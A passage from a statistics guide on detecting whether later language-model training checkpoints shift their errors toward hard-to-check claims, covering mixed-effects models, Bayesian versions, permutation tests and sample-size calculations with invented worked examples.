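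There are good reasons to stay close to the maximal model when testing for skew. Matuschek and colleagues based their advice on the small samples typical of psycholinguistics and say that much larger experiments may be different. A comparison of checkpoints can often include hundreds of prompts. They also point out that in balanced linear models, the choice of random effects changes the standard errors but not the estimated effects. This isn't true of logistic models, where removing a random effect can change β₃ itself.

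The maximal model may still fail to converge, which means the software finds no stable solution. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) attributes this mostly to models that are too complex for the data, not to poor algorithms. Failures are likely here because five claims per class and output, each marked right or wrong, give little information about any one prompt's skew. *If Probable, Then Acceptable?* (2025), a study of how language models judge conditional statements, ran into such problems with the full set of slopes and kept only intercepts. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes a different fallback for one of its analyses: if the model with the interaction failed, an additive model without it became the main result. An analyst testing for skew can't drop the interaction, because it is the effect being tested.

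It is better to decide in advance which terms to remove. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infants across many laboratories, planned to remove slopes for less central effects first, starting with an interaction. For skew, the same principle reverses the order, because p₃ protects the coefficient under test. The analyst can first set the correlations to zero, then remove p₁ or p₂ if necessary, and keep p₃ until last. Coding both variables as −½ and +½ also helps, because with 0 and 1, uncorrelated slopes would force prompts to vary at least as much at B as at A. The change in coding does not affect the fixed coefficient β₃.

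### Missing terms and variances of zero

Leaving out a random effect can also make a test more likely to miss a real difference. The first version of Mandujano Reyes's comparison of six models had a random intercept for the subject of the question, such as law or physics, but none for the question itself. Its standard error for a difference between two models was close to that of a comparison that ignored the shared questions. All six models answered questions in every subject, so a difficult subject lowered all their scores and largely cancelled out of the differences between them. Adding an intercept for each question lowered the standard error from 1.57 to 1.30 points, as described earlier, which is close to the 1.28 from a typical paired test. The p-value for a test of whether the six models differed at all also fell, from 0.009 to 0.0005.

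The equivalent mistake for checkpoints would be to include a term for the topic but not the prompt, or for the prompt but not the individual slot. Mandujano Reyes suggests checking whether the standard error resembles that of an unpaired comparison even though the random effects have a sizeable variance. If so, the term that pairs the observations is probably missing. These results come from a linear model that scores right answers as 1 and wrong answers as 0. For such scores, Mandujano Reyes recommends confirming the result with a logistic model or a rank-based test.

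The opposite failure is harder to notice. In an early version of a simulation with weakly clustered right-or-wrong data, the mixed model estimated the variance of both random effects as exactly zero. Such a fit is called *singular*, and it gives the same standard errors as a model that assumes independence. An estimate of zero means only that the model could not detect the variance, which may still exist, as it did here.

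Standard errors clustered by prompt provide a useful check on the result because they do not depend on the mixed model's variance estimates. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages in a conversation affect language models' judgements, includes this check. Its mixed model attributed 6.6% of the variance to test items and 2.6% to differences between language models. An ordinary regression with standard errors clustered by item gave effects with the same signs and the same pattern of significance. If the two methods disagree, the correlation within groups may vary between groups, which a single variance can't represent.

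### From coefficients back to error rates

The coefficients of a logistic mixed model are *conditional*, meaning they describe the change for one prompt with given random effects. The ratio of odds ratios from the table of counts is a *population average* over all prompts. The two differ even when the model is correct, because averaging many S-shaped curves with different midpoints produces a flatter curve.

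The next table shows the coefficients that would reproduce the four invented error rates exactly if prompts differed only in their intercept p₀:

| Standard deviation of p₀ | β₀ | β₁ | β₂ | β₃ | e^β₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.20 | −0.98 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 2.03 |
| 1 | −2.56 | −1.05 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 2.10 |
| 2 | −3.42 | −1.30 | 1.19 | 0.89 | 2.44 |

Two research groups could therefore report ratios of 2.03 and 2.44 for checkpoints with identical error rates, only because one group's prompts varied more in difficulty.

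Statisticians often convert a conditional coefficient to a population-average one by dividing it by √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the intercept. This approximation shrinks the coefficient too much when errors are rare. For σ = 2, it would turn 0.89 into 0.58, but the correct population average is 0.71. At low error rates the logistic curve is almost exponential, so averaging multiplies all four odds by nearly the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

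Simulation is more reliable. The analyst draws several thousand sets of random effects from the fitted distributions, calculates the four error rates for each set and averages them, then uses the averages to calculate the ratio of rate ratios and the difference in differences. Repeating the procedure for many plausible values of the coefficients and variances gives confidence intervals. Setting the random effects to zero gives the error rate for a typical prompt, not the average rate. With σ = 2, the typical-prompt rate for A's checkable claims would be 3.2%, compared with an average of 10%.

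A count model with a logarithmic link largely avoids the problem. A random intercept multiplies all four expected error rates by the same factor, so β₃ remains 0.69 no matter how much the prompts differ. This no longer holds if the slopes also vary.

### A series of checkpoints

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training. To use them all, the analyst replaces B with a continuous variable t, which might be 0 at the first checkpoint and 1 at the last:

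log-odds(wrong) = β₀ + β₁·t + β₂·H + β₃·(t × H) + random effects

If the log-odds change steadily, β₃ is the logarithm of the ratio of odds ratios over the whole period, and one test covers all the checkpoints. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) uses a similar structure to study how the amount of reasoning affects success on practical tasks. Its model has a slope across four levels of reasoning effort, which can differ between easy, medium and hard tasks. For checkpoints, t replaces effort and the class of claim replaces difficulty.

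The simplest choice for t is the number of training steps, though equal numbers of steps don't always change a model equally. Another choice is the distance from the starting model, for example the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average log ratio of the later checkpoint's probability for an output to the starting model's, taken over outputs written by the later checkpoint. Distance makes runs with different training settings easier to compare, but it also increases when training changes only the style of the outputs, so the slope measures skew per unit of change of any kind.

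Suppose the invented dataset had three more checkpoints at equal intervals between A and B, each with 400 outputs, and the log-odds fell steadily. Halfway through, the error rates would be 6.4% and 17.9%. The estimate of β₃ would still be 0.71. If the claims were independent, increasing the number of labelled claims from 8,000 to 20,000 in this way would reduce its standard error from 0.159 to 0.139. Using all 20,000 labels on A and B would reduce it to 0.101. Labelling more claims from A and B is therefore a better way to estimate a straight trend precisely, but intermediate checkpoints show whether the skew grows steadily, appears suddenly or later disappears.

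The random effects also have to change. The prompt term becomes `(1 + t * H | prompt)`, and a term `(1 + H | checkpoint)` accounts for the fact that individual checkpoints can lie above or below the trend for reasons unrelated to the sampled claims. Without the checkpoint term, a temporary fluctuation may look like strong evidence of a trend when there are thousands of claims per checkpoint.

If the checkpoints come from several training runs, the analyst adds `(1 + t * H | run)`, which lets the skew develop at a different rate in each run. DEPART uses such a random slope for each of its seven language models. Separate fixed slopes would be less stable with so few models, because nothing would pull extreme estimates towards the average. With a single run, the analyst cannot estimate the variation between runs, so the conclusion applies only to that run.

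### Testing pairs of checkpoints

Five checkpoints form ten pairs, and testing each pair for skew greatly increases the risk of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and compared all six pairs. Without correction, at least one comparison was significant in 19.2% of simulations. This is lower than the roughly 26% expected from six independent tests because pairs that share a model give correlated results. A single test of whether any of the models differed gave a false positive in 5.2% of simulations.

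The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of ten pairs would need a p-value below 0.005. In the simulation it reduced the false positive rate to 4.2%. *Holm's method* is slightly less strict, comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. Of the 15 pairs among the six real models, 5 differed significantly before correction and 3 afterwards with either method. In the mixed model, only two of those three were significant, because the third had a p-value of 0.0034 and the Bonferroni threshold was 0.0033.

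The correction has to include every comparison the analyst made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models and corrected for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Only average scores were available, so the test could not pair the models' answers. A paired test might have found more of these gaps significant.

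A trend test avoids most of this correction because it is a single test, but it can miss skew that rises and then falls. If that pattern is plausible, the analyst can treat checkpoints as separate categories and first test all the interactions together (four coefficients for five checkpoints). Pairwise tests can then show where the changes occurred.

### Bayesian versions and sparse data

A mixed model can fail when one of the four cells contains very few errors. If B made no checkable errors at all, the best-fitting β₁ would be minus infinity and the best-fitting β₃ plus infinity. The software would report a large finite estimate for each, with an even larger standard error. The z statistic would be close to zero, even though the data might contain strong evidence of skew. A likelihood-ratio test still works in this case, but it gives no usable estimate.

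One solution is a Bayesian model, which combines the data with a *prior*, a probability distribution for each coefficient before seeing the data, to obtain a *posterior*. A normal prior for β₃ with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives 95% probability to ratios of odds ratios between 0.14 and 7.1. The estimate then stays finite even when one cell has no errors, but its size depends heavily on the prior. The analyst should therefore try several priors and also report the upper bound on B's checkable error rate.

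HiBayES, a paper and software package from the UK AI Security Institute, uses hierarchical models, which estimate each group partly from its own data and partly from the average of similar groups. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this for evaluations with fewer than 20 observations per group, where standard errors that assume a large sample are unreliable. The software draws samples from the posterior in four separate chains, which should agree if the calculation has worked.

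The prior needs care in a test of skew. In several examples, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior for the spread between domains that makes values above 0.2 in log-odds unlikely. A similarly narrow prior on the interaction could almost erase the estimated skew. For the invented estimate of 0.71, with the standard error of 0.24 from strong clustering within classes, a normal prior with standard deviation 1 lowers the ratio of odds ratios from 2.03 to about 1.96, while one with standard deviation 0.1 lowers it to 1.11.

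The posterior gives the probability that a difference is large enough to matter, which a p-value does not. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (Corani, Benavoli and colleagues, 2016) calculates the probability that two classifiers are equally accurate for practical purposes. For skew, the analyst might decide in advance that ratios below 1.25 are too small to matter. With a very wide prior and the standard error of 0.24, the invented data give a probability of about 98% that the ratio of odds ratios is above 1.25.

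The posterior of β₃ measures the skew directly. Luettgau and colleagues instead compare two models' separate intervals, inferring a difference if the intervals do not overlap and equivalence if one lies entirely inside the other. Neither rule is suitable here. The first is too strict, because two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when the estimates are 3.9 standard errors apart, while a difference between independent estimates is already significant at 2.8. The second can wrongly indicate equivalence when the data are poor, because a very wide interval can contain a narrow one.

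They also state that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything together. This is reasonable to the extent that the model pulls extreme differences towards the average. But the model doesn't protect coefficients with very wide priors in this way, and it doesn't correct for an analyst trying several definitions of "hard-to-check" and reporting the most striking result.

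*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. On a benchmark of practical tasks, the Bayesian estimates of the effect of reasoning changed only a quarter as much with the amount of data as estimates from bootstrapping whole groups. That favours Bayesian models when data are scarce, although a strong prior also makes wrong estimates stable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses only non-Bayesian methods but describes reporting no uncertainty as a far greater risk than choosing the wrong school of statistics. With 400 prompts and dozens of errors in every cell, as in the invented dataset, a Bayesian model with wide priors and an ordinary mixed model should give nearly the same answer.

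## When is a permutation test valid, and what should be shuffled?

A mixed-effects model needs assumptions about how prompts and outputs vary, which sparse data may not support. A *permutation test* avoids most of these assumptions by shuffling labels that would be interchangeable if the null hypothesis were true, then counting how often the shuffled data give a result at least as extreme as the real one. For skew, it is hard to choose which labels to shuffle, because the easiest ones to shuffle are interchangeable only if the two checkpoints do not differ at all.

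### The algorithm

*Randomization Inference* (Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh, 2024) begins with an experiment by the statistician R. A. Fisher. A colleague claimed to be able to tell whether the tea or the milk had been poured into a cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and presented them in random order. There are 70 ways to choose which four of the eight cups had the milk poured first, so someone who was only guessing would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70. This is the p-value for a perfect performance, and it requires no assumption about normal distributions.

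For two checkpoints that have answered the same prompts, the procedure is:

1. Choose a statistic that measures skew and calculate it from the real data.
2. Toss a coin for each prompt. On heads, swap the labels, so that A's whole output counts as B's and B's as A's.
3. Recalculate the statistic.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The p-value is the proportion of arrangements, including the real one, in which the statistic is at least as far from zero as in the real data.

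A simple statistic takes B's hard-to-check errors minus its checkable errors on each prompt, subtracts the same quantity for A, and adds up the results. Here are six invented prompts:

| Prompt | A: checkable errors | A: hard-to-check errors | B: checkable errors | B: hard-to-check errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 |
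| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +2 |

The differences add up to 8. Swapping the outputs for a prompt reverses the sign of its difference, so prompt 4's +3 becomes −3. There are 2⁶ = 64 sign patterns, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. The sum is 10 if all six signs are positive and 8 if the only negative is one of the three differences of size 1. Every other pattern gives less than 8. So four patterns have a sum of at least 8, and reversing every sign in them gives the four with a sum of −8 or lower. The two-sided p-value is therefore 8/64 = 0.125, and the one-sided p-value is 4/64 = 0.0625.

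The software by Chandrahas lists every sign pattern in this way for up to 12 differences. With 400 prompts there are more than 10¹²⁰ patterns, so the analyst has to sample them at random. In the full invented dataset, the sum is +40, equivalent to the difference in differences of 2 points. If the claims are independent, the sums from random swaps have a standard deviation of about 29, and the p-value is about 0.17, as before.

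### Three shuffles and the hypotheses they test

Observations are *exchangeable* under a hypothesis if swapping them doesn't change the probability of the data. Ritzwoller and colleagues explain that when observations are exchangeable, a permutation test is *exact* for any statistic, meaning that its false-positive rate does not exceed the chosen level, however small the sample. The conclusions the test can support therefore depend on what the analyst shuffles.

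Swapping whole outputs within prompts tests whether the two checkpoints behave identically in every respect. It keeps each output's claims together, so the test is valid however errors within an output depend on each other. It also keeps each comparison within one prompt, so prompt difficulty does not matter.

We can also discard the correct claims and shuffle the checkpoint labels among the individual errors. This is *Fisher's exact test* on the error counts, and it uses the same reasoning as the teacup experiment. The invented dataset has 1,000 errors. B made 400 of them, and 720 of the 1,000 are in hard-to-check claims. If the labels were random, B would have 400 × 0.72 = 288 hard-to-check errors on average, with a standard deviation of 7.0. B actually has 320, and the p-value is below 1 in 100,000.

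An important advantage of Fisher's exact test is that its null hypothesis allows B to be better overall, because every shuffle leaves B with 400 errors and A with 600. The null hypothesis is only that an error from B is as likely to be hard to check as an error from A, which means a ratio of rate ratios of 1 if the mix of claims is constant. The drawback is that the test treats all 1,000 errors as independent. If they came in groups of five, each from one output and one class, there would be only 200 independent events, and B's excess would fall from 4.6 standard deviations to about 2.

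Geneticists face the same choice between shuffling genes and shuffling the tissue samples in which they measured them. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, recommend shuffling samples because genes are usually not independent. For checkpoints, outputs correspond to samples and errors to genes.

The analyst could also shuffle the class labels within each output. If an output has five claims of each class and two errors, both in hard-to-check claims, a random relabelling would put both errors there with probability 10/45, or 22%. Over all of B's outputs, shuffling would put about 200 of the 400 errors in hard-to-check claims. The actual number is 320, which is at least 12 standard deviations higher. A's 400 out of 600 is also at least 8 standard deviations above what shuffling would give. Both results show that errors depend on class. Two checkpoints that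 each had error rates of 10% in one class and 20% in the other would give the same kind of result, so this shuffle doesn't test for a change between checkpoints.

### When B simply makes fewer errors

A later checkpoint usually makes fewer errors than an earlier one. When it does, the hypothesis that both behave identically is false even without skew, so rejecting it is uninformative about skew unless the test statistic responds only to skew.

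DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, describe the same problem in tests of whether a model is equally accurate for two groups of people. Shuffling group membership tests the *strong* null hypothesis that the groups' data have the same distribution, but the analyst usually wants to test the *weak* null hypothesis that a particular measure of accuracy is equal for both groups. If the groups differ in other ways, the test may reject the null hypothesis even though the model is equally accurate for both. They note that open-source fairness software included permutation tests that were not valid for their stated use.

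The sum of differences is fairly robust to this problem. Sign flips remain exact if each prompt's difference is as likely to be positive as negative at every size. Ritzwoller and colleagues show that in large samples the differences only need to average zero. The spread of the shuffled sums depends on the average squared difference, which equals the variance when the mean is zero. An analyst can therefore use this test when B is better overall, provided that "no skew" means an equal fall in percentage points.

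If "no skew" means an equal proportional fall, the same statistic gives the wrong answer. Suppose that B's rates had fallen to 4% and 8%, so that both were 60% lower than A's. The sum would be about −120 with a standard deviation of 27, and the test would report a highly significant shift away from hard-to-check claims. A different statistic, the logarithm of the ratio of rate ratios, would be close to zero. However, swapping outputs then gives a reference distribution that is too narrow. The next table assumes independent claims, 400 prompts, and rates of 10% and 20% at A, with both rates falling by the same proportion:

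| Fall in both error rates | True standard deviation of the log ratio | Standard deviation across shuffles | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.114 | 0.114 | 5% |
| 60% | 0.156 | 0.138 | 8% |
| 80% | 0.207 | 0.149 | 16% |
| 90% | 0.284 | 0.155 | 29% |

The shuffled ratios vary too little because each shuffle mixes A's outputs with B's. B makes only 80 checkable errors after a 60% fall, and this small count causes most of the uncertainty in the observed ratio. In a typical shuffle, each checkpoint has about 140 checkable errors, which makes the ratio less variable.

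The spread can also be wrong when the checkpoints answered different prompts and the analyst shuffles all outputs together. Chung and Romano (2013), in *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests*, explain that a test based on a difference in means is then safe only if the two groups are equal in size or variance. Suppose B's error rates are 4% and 14%, both lower than A's by the same number of percentage points. The number of hard-to-check errors minus the number of checkable errors per output has a variance of 1.25 for A and 0.79 for B. With 100 outputs from A and 400 from B, the false-positive rate at the 5% level is about 9%. With 400 from A and 100 from B, it is about 2.5%, so the test would miss real skew too often.

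A test with too narrow a reference distribution can also lead an analyst to report the wrong direction. If the true skew is slightly negative but the estimate happens to be positive, the test may reject because the reference spread is too small, and the analyst will then report a shift towards hard-to-check claims.

### Dividing by the standard error in each shuffle

The usual remedy is to *studentize* the statistic, or divide it by its standard error. The analyst has to recalculate the standard error in every shuffle from that shuffle's counts. A shuffle with 140 checkable errors per checkpoint then has a smaller standard error than the real data, which have only 80 at B. The real and shuffled statistics both have a standard deviation of about 1 after this division, so the comparison is fair again.

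Janssen (1997), in *Studentized permutation tests for non-i.i.d. hypotheses and the generalized Behrens-Fisher problem*, proved that a studentized permutation test works for comparing two means when the variances differ. Chung and Romano extended the result to medians and many other quantities. The test stays exact if the two distributions are identical. If they differ but the quantity being compared is equal, the false-positive rate approaches the chosen level as the sample grows. The theory does not specify how large the sample must be.

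Ritzwoller and colleagues compared the ordinary and studentized permutation tests on the earnings of 50,742 Americans. They shifted the log earnings of men and women to have the same mean, then repeatedly drew samples of 100 people. The ordinary test rejected equal means too often, especially after they reduced the variance among women to a third. The studentized test rejected at about the right rate both with and without that reduction.

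These results are for independent groups. For matched pairs, *Permuting Incomplete Paired Data* (2016) describes earlier work that recommends swapping the two members of each pair and studentizing the mean difference. Applying this to a ratio of four error rates extends that recommendation, but the reasoning is the same. The standard error should be calculated by prompt to allow for dependence between errors. If the claims are independent, the invented dataset's log ratio of 0.693 is 5.1 standard deviations from zero under ordinary shuffles and 4.8 when studentized.

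Studentizing doesn't change the p-value in the six-prompt example, which is still 0.125. Flipping signs doesn't change the sum of the squared differences, so the arrangements with the largest sums also have the largest studentized values.

### Shuffles that allow for an overall improvement

Ideally, a shuffle would remove only the interaction and leave the overall improvement and the difference between the classes intact. Anderson and ter Braak (2003), in *Permutation tests for multi-factorial analysis of variance*, show why this is generally impossible with the standard F-ratio statistic. An exact test of one effect requires holding the other effects constant by shuffling only within their levels. For skew, this means shuffling only among claims that share both a checkpoint and a class. Every claim then stays in its own cell of the two-by-two table, so the shuffle can't produce any table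 other than the observed one.

Their alternative is to shuffle *residuals*, what remains after subtracting the estimated effects of checkpoint and class. In the invented dataset, the overall error rate is 12.5%, checkpoint A's is 15%, and the rate for checkable claims is 7%. Without an interaction, A's error rate on checkable claims would be 15 + 7 − 12.5 = 9.5%, so a wrong checkable claim from A has a residual of 90.5 points and a right one has −9.5. In simulations with five observations per cell, this approximate test had a false-positive rate close to 5%, and it had more power than the usual F-test when the data were strongly skewed. But Anderson and ter Braak point out that permutation tests assume equal variances. That assumption fails here, because the variance of a right-or-wrong verdict is 0.16 at a 20% error rate and 0.038 at 4%.

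Some designs also allow *synchronized permutations*, which exchange the same number of observations between A and B in each class, so that an equal improvement in both classes cancels out. Good's *Analysis of MultiFactor Experimental Designs* describes them as exact, unlike unrestricted shuffling. They still require equal variances. *A comparison of efficient permutation tests for unbalanced ANOVA* (Hahn, Konietschke and Salmaso, 2013) simulated small two-by-two experiments in which the smallest groups had the largest variances. One synchronized test had false-positive rates of up to 8%. A studentized test that shuffled all observations together also rejected somewhat too often, so studentizing does not fully solve the problem in very small samples.

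For skew on the ratio scale, it is probably better to include the overall improvement in the null hypothesis. The analyst fits the count model without its interaction term, calculates how much each prompt contributes to the evidence for the missing term (the prompt's *score*), and flips the signs of the scores at random. *Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that such a test has the correct false-positive rate in large samples if the scores average zero under the null hypothesis.

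The scores are easy to calculate for the invented dataset because every output has the same number of claims. Let cA and hA be A's checkable and hard-to-check errors on a prompt, and cB and hB the same for B. B made 40% of all errors, and 72% of all errors were hard to check, so the score is

(0.6 × 0.28 × hB) − (0.6 × 0.72 × cB) − (0.4 × 0.28 × hA) + (0.4 × 0.72 × cA).

The scores for the 400 prompts add up to 32, which is how many more hard-to-check errors B makes (320) than expected without skew (288). If the claims are independent, random sign flips give totals with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so 32 is 4.9 standard deviations from zero. Fisher's exact test gives a similar result, but flipping one score per prompt also allows for dependence between errors. The calculation still works if B makes no checkable errors, in which case the log ratio would be infinite. If the mix of claims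 changes, the weights have to come from a fitted model with an offset.

*Inference in generalized linear models with robustness to misspecified variances* (2022) refines the test for cases where the model gets the variance wrong, as a Poisson model does when errors are clustered. *Robust Inference for Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2024) extends it to repeated measurements on the same subject. The analyst can obtain a confidence interval by testing many values of the interaction coefficient and keeping those the test does not reject. *Robust confidence intervals for generalized linear models* (2026) develops intervals from sign-flip tests.

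### The number of shuffles and p-values of zero

With m random shuffles, of which b give a statistic at least as extreme as the real one, the natural estimate of the p-value is b/m. Phipson and Smyth show that using it makes false positives too frequent. With 20 shuffles and a 5% level, the test rejects when b is 0 or 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the real statistic is equally likely to occupy any of the 21 places in the ranking, so this happens with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. They recommend

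p = (b + 1)/(m + 1)

which counts the real arrangement as one of the possibilities. If none of 9,999 shuffles is as extreme as the real data, the p-value is 0.0001, not zero. No correction is necessary when the analyst lists every arrangement, as in the six-prompt example, because the real one is already on the list.

The difference matters most when there are many tests. Phipson and Smyth give the example of testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene had an effect, about 30 would have an estimated p-value of exactly zero, and these would stay significant after any correction for multiple testing. Some software for evaluating language models can also produce p-values of zero. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) defines the p-value as the proportion of shuffles that exceed the real result. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets a minimum p-value of 0.0001.

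With the corrected formula, using too few shuffles reduces power but does not cause false positives. A p-value near 0.05 varies between sets of shuffles with a standard deviation of about 0.007 for 1,000 shuffles and 0.002 for 10,000. Ten thousand is usually enough, unless the analyst needs very small p-values to correct for many comparisons. More shuffles only bring the result closer to what every possible arrangement would give, so they cannot make up for too few prompts.

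### Several outputs per prompt

If each checkpoint answers every prompt five times, the analyst can average the five outputs to get one difference per prompt, then flip the signs of those differences. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares language models' replies with human ones this way, averaging over the models first and then flipping the signs of the prompts' differences 20,000 times.

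The analyst could also shuffle the ten individual outputs of each prompt, which can be divided into two groups of five in 252 ways. This test is exact if both checkpoints behave identically on every prompt. It is unsuitable for generalising to new prompts, because the true skew may vary between prompts. If the skew averages zero but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of half an error per output, then with the variances in the invented dataset, shuffling individual outputs would give false positives about 11% of the time. Averaging first would keep the rate near 5%.

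In practice, the choice of unit can also determine whether a difference is statistically significant. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) compares methods for selecting varied answers from pools of candidates, using one test that pairs results by question and another that pairs them by pool. For one comparison, only the test by pool found a significant difference. That test shows whether the difference would recur with new pools for the same questions. The paper treats the test by question as its main result.

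### More than two classes or checkpoints

With three or more classes of verifiability, each prompt has several differences. The analyst flips the signs of all of a prompt's differences together, which preserves the correlations between them, and combines the totals into one statistic. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a version of *Hotelling's T²*, which adds up squared differences after adjusting for their variances and correlations. A test for skew should use contrasts between classes as the differences, such as medium minus easy and hard minus easy. Otherwise, the test would also respond to an equal improvement in every class.

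This statistic is sensitive to any pattern of changes. If the classes have a natural order, a single weighted sum usually has more power. For example, easy, medium and hard claims can have weights of −1, 0 and +1. The sum for each prompt is then B's weighted errors minus A's, and the rest of the test is the same as with two classes. If the analyst wants to know which classes differ, the largest studentized contrast is useful because its reference distribution already accounts for testing several contrasts.

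To compare several checkpoints, the analyst shuffles the checkpoint labels among all outputs for the same prompt. *PerfArena* (2026) similarly tests whether language models that write fast code differ at all. It shuffles which model produced which solution within each cell of its data, then compares the spread of the models' ratings before and after shuffling. Testing several checkpoints for skew would require a statistic that measures differences in skew and, again, a separate standard error for each shuffle.

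*Permuting longitudinal data despite all the dependencies* (2015) studied a studentized permutation test for repeated measurements. In simulations, the test was accurate with four measurements per subject. With eight measurements and groups of unequal size, it rejected the null hypothesis somewhat too often or too rarely when testing interactions. An analyst with many checkpoints and few prompts should simulate the planned test before relying on it.

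### Choosing between a permutation test and a mixed model

A permutation test is the better choice when two checkpoints are compared on the same prompts and the dependence between errors is uncertain. It is also useful when a mixed model fails to converge or estimates a variance of exactly zero. It loses little power in large samples. Ritzwoller and colleagues report that, for testing the mean of normally distributed differences, the sign-flip test is asymptotically as powerful as the best available test.

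Shuffling can also correct for a biased statistic. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a study of whether basketball players are more likely to score after several hits in a row. Each player took 100 shots, and the researchers subtracted the success rate after streaks of misses from the rate after streaks of hits. This difference is below zero on average even if every shot is independent, and the original tests ignored the bias. Shuffled sequences have the same bias, so comparing the real sequence with them is fair, and a reanalysis found evidence of streaks. Later work found that this evidence came entirely from one player. Similarly, an analyst comparing checkpoints should check whether the result depends on one unusual prompt.

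A mixed model is more useful than a permutation test for complicated designs, such as those with several training runs, missing outputs, or claims whose position in the output matters. It estimates the size of the skew and how much it varies between prompts, while a basic permutation test gives only a p-value. In Good's simulations of experiments with several factors, analysis of variance was often more powerful than unrestricted permutation and was robust to departures from normality.

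If the two methods disagree, the first thing to check is whether they use the same scale. The invented dataset, for example, gives a z of 4.4 in odds but only 1.4 in percentage points.

If the scales match and only the permutation test is significant, the analyst may have forgotten to studentize or may have shuffled individual claims. The disagreement can also come from the mixed model, for instance when B has almost no checkable errors. If only the mixed model is significant, it may lack a random slope for the skew, or there may be too few prompts or training runs for the permutation test to reach significance at all.

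In fixed-slot tasks, the permutation test and the mixed model can disagree even when both are correct. Swapping outputs treats the slots as fixed, so the permutation test's results apply to these slots, while the results of a mixed model with random slopes for slots apply to the wider set they came from.

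## How many errors, prompts and training runs are needed?

Power depends much more on the number of errors than on the number of claims, because the standard error of the ratio of rate ratios depends almost entirely on four error counts. A study with 100,000 labelled claims can still have little power if checkpoint B makes only ten checkable errors. A conclusion about a training method also requires several training runs, however many errors each run produces.

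### From a ratio to a number of errors

For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the true value has to lie 2.80 standard errors from the null value. The test rejects beyond 1.96 standard errors, and the other 0.84 leaves only a 20% chance that the estimate falls short of that threshold. If errors are rare and independent, the four error counts needed to detect a ratio of rate ratios R therefore satisfy

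1/w₁ + 1/w₂ + 1/w₃ + 1/w₄ = (log R / 2.80)²

If all four counts equal w, the left side is 4/w, and w = 31.4/(log R)². The last two columns below assume that 4% of claims are wrong in every cell of the two-by-two table:

| Ratio to detect | Errors per cell | Claims per cell | Claims per cell, design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 1,650 | 3,300 |
| 1.5 | 191 | 4,775 | 9,550 |
| 1.25 | 631 | 15,775 | 31,550 |

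If claims are independent, a test on the invented dataset has 80% power to detect a ratio of about 1.5. Strong clustering of errors within a class, which raised the standard error to 0.216 earlier, increases the smallest ratio detectable with the same power to about 1.8.

In practice the four counts are rarely equal, and the smallest one dominates the sum. This means that a better model needs a larger study. Suppose A's error rates are 10% and 20%, as in the invented dataset, the true ratio is 1.5, and B becomes steadily more accurate. With five claims per class in each output, the requirements are roughly as follows:

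| B's checkable error rate | B's hard-to-check error rate | Claims per cell | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 12% | 2,310 | 460 |
| 2% | 6% | 3,900 | 780 |
| 1% | 3% | 7,080 | 1,420 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 13,450 | 2,690 |

Comparing low rates requires many replies, even when the test includes no interaction. Kaplan (2026) calculates in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies per model to distinguish a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Published rates of misbehaviour in fine-tuned open models are often that low. In Kaplan's data, the correlation between paraphrases of the same question multiplied the variance by up to three.

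An analyst who can label only a fixed number of claims can reduce the variance by labelling more of them in cells with low error rates. The variance is smallest when the number of claims in each cell is proportional to 1/√e, where e is that cell's error rate. For the invented rates, this means labelling about 3,100 of B's checkable claims and between 1,390 and 1,960 claims in each of the other cells. The total is still 8,000, but the variance falls by 10%. If B's rates were 1% and 3%, the variance would fall by 24%.

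### Why skew takes more data than improvement

It is much easier to show that B is better than A than to show that it improved more in one class. Gelman (2018), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why with a simple experiment. If half of N people receive a treatment, the estimated average effect has a standard error of 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome. To test whether the effect differs between men and women, the researcher subtracts one group's effect from the other's. Each effect is estimated from only half the people, so the difference has a standard error of 4σ/√N and four times the variance of the average effect.

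If the interaction is also half the size of the average effect, its expected z statistic is a quarter as large, and detecting it with the same power requires sixteen times the sample. A study with 80% power for the average effect then has 10% power for the interaction. The interaction estimates that reach significance are, on average, more than three times the true value.

The factor of 16 depends on the size of the interaction. Gelman gives three cases with an average effect of 20 in a second post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction, explained* (2023). The factor is 16 if the effects in the two groups are 15 and 25, 4 if they are 10 and 30, and 1 if they are 0 and 40.

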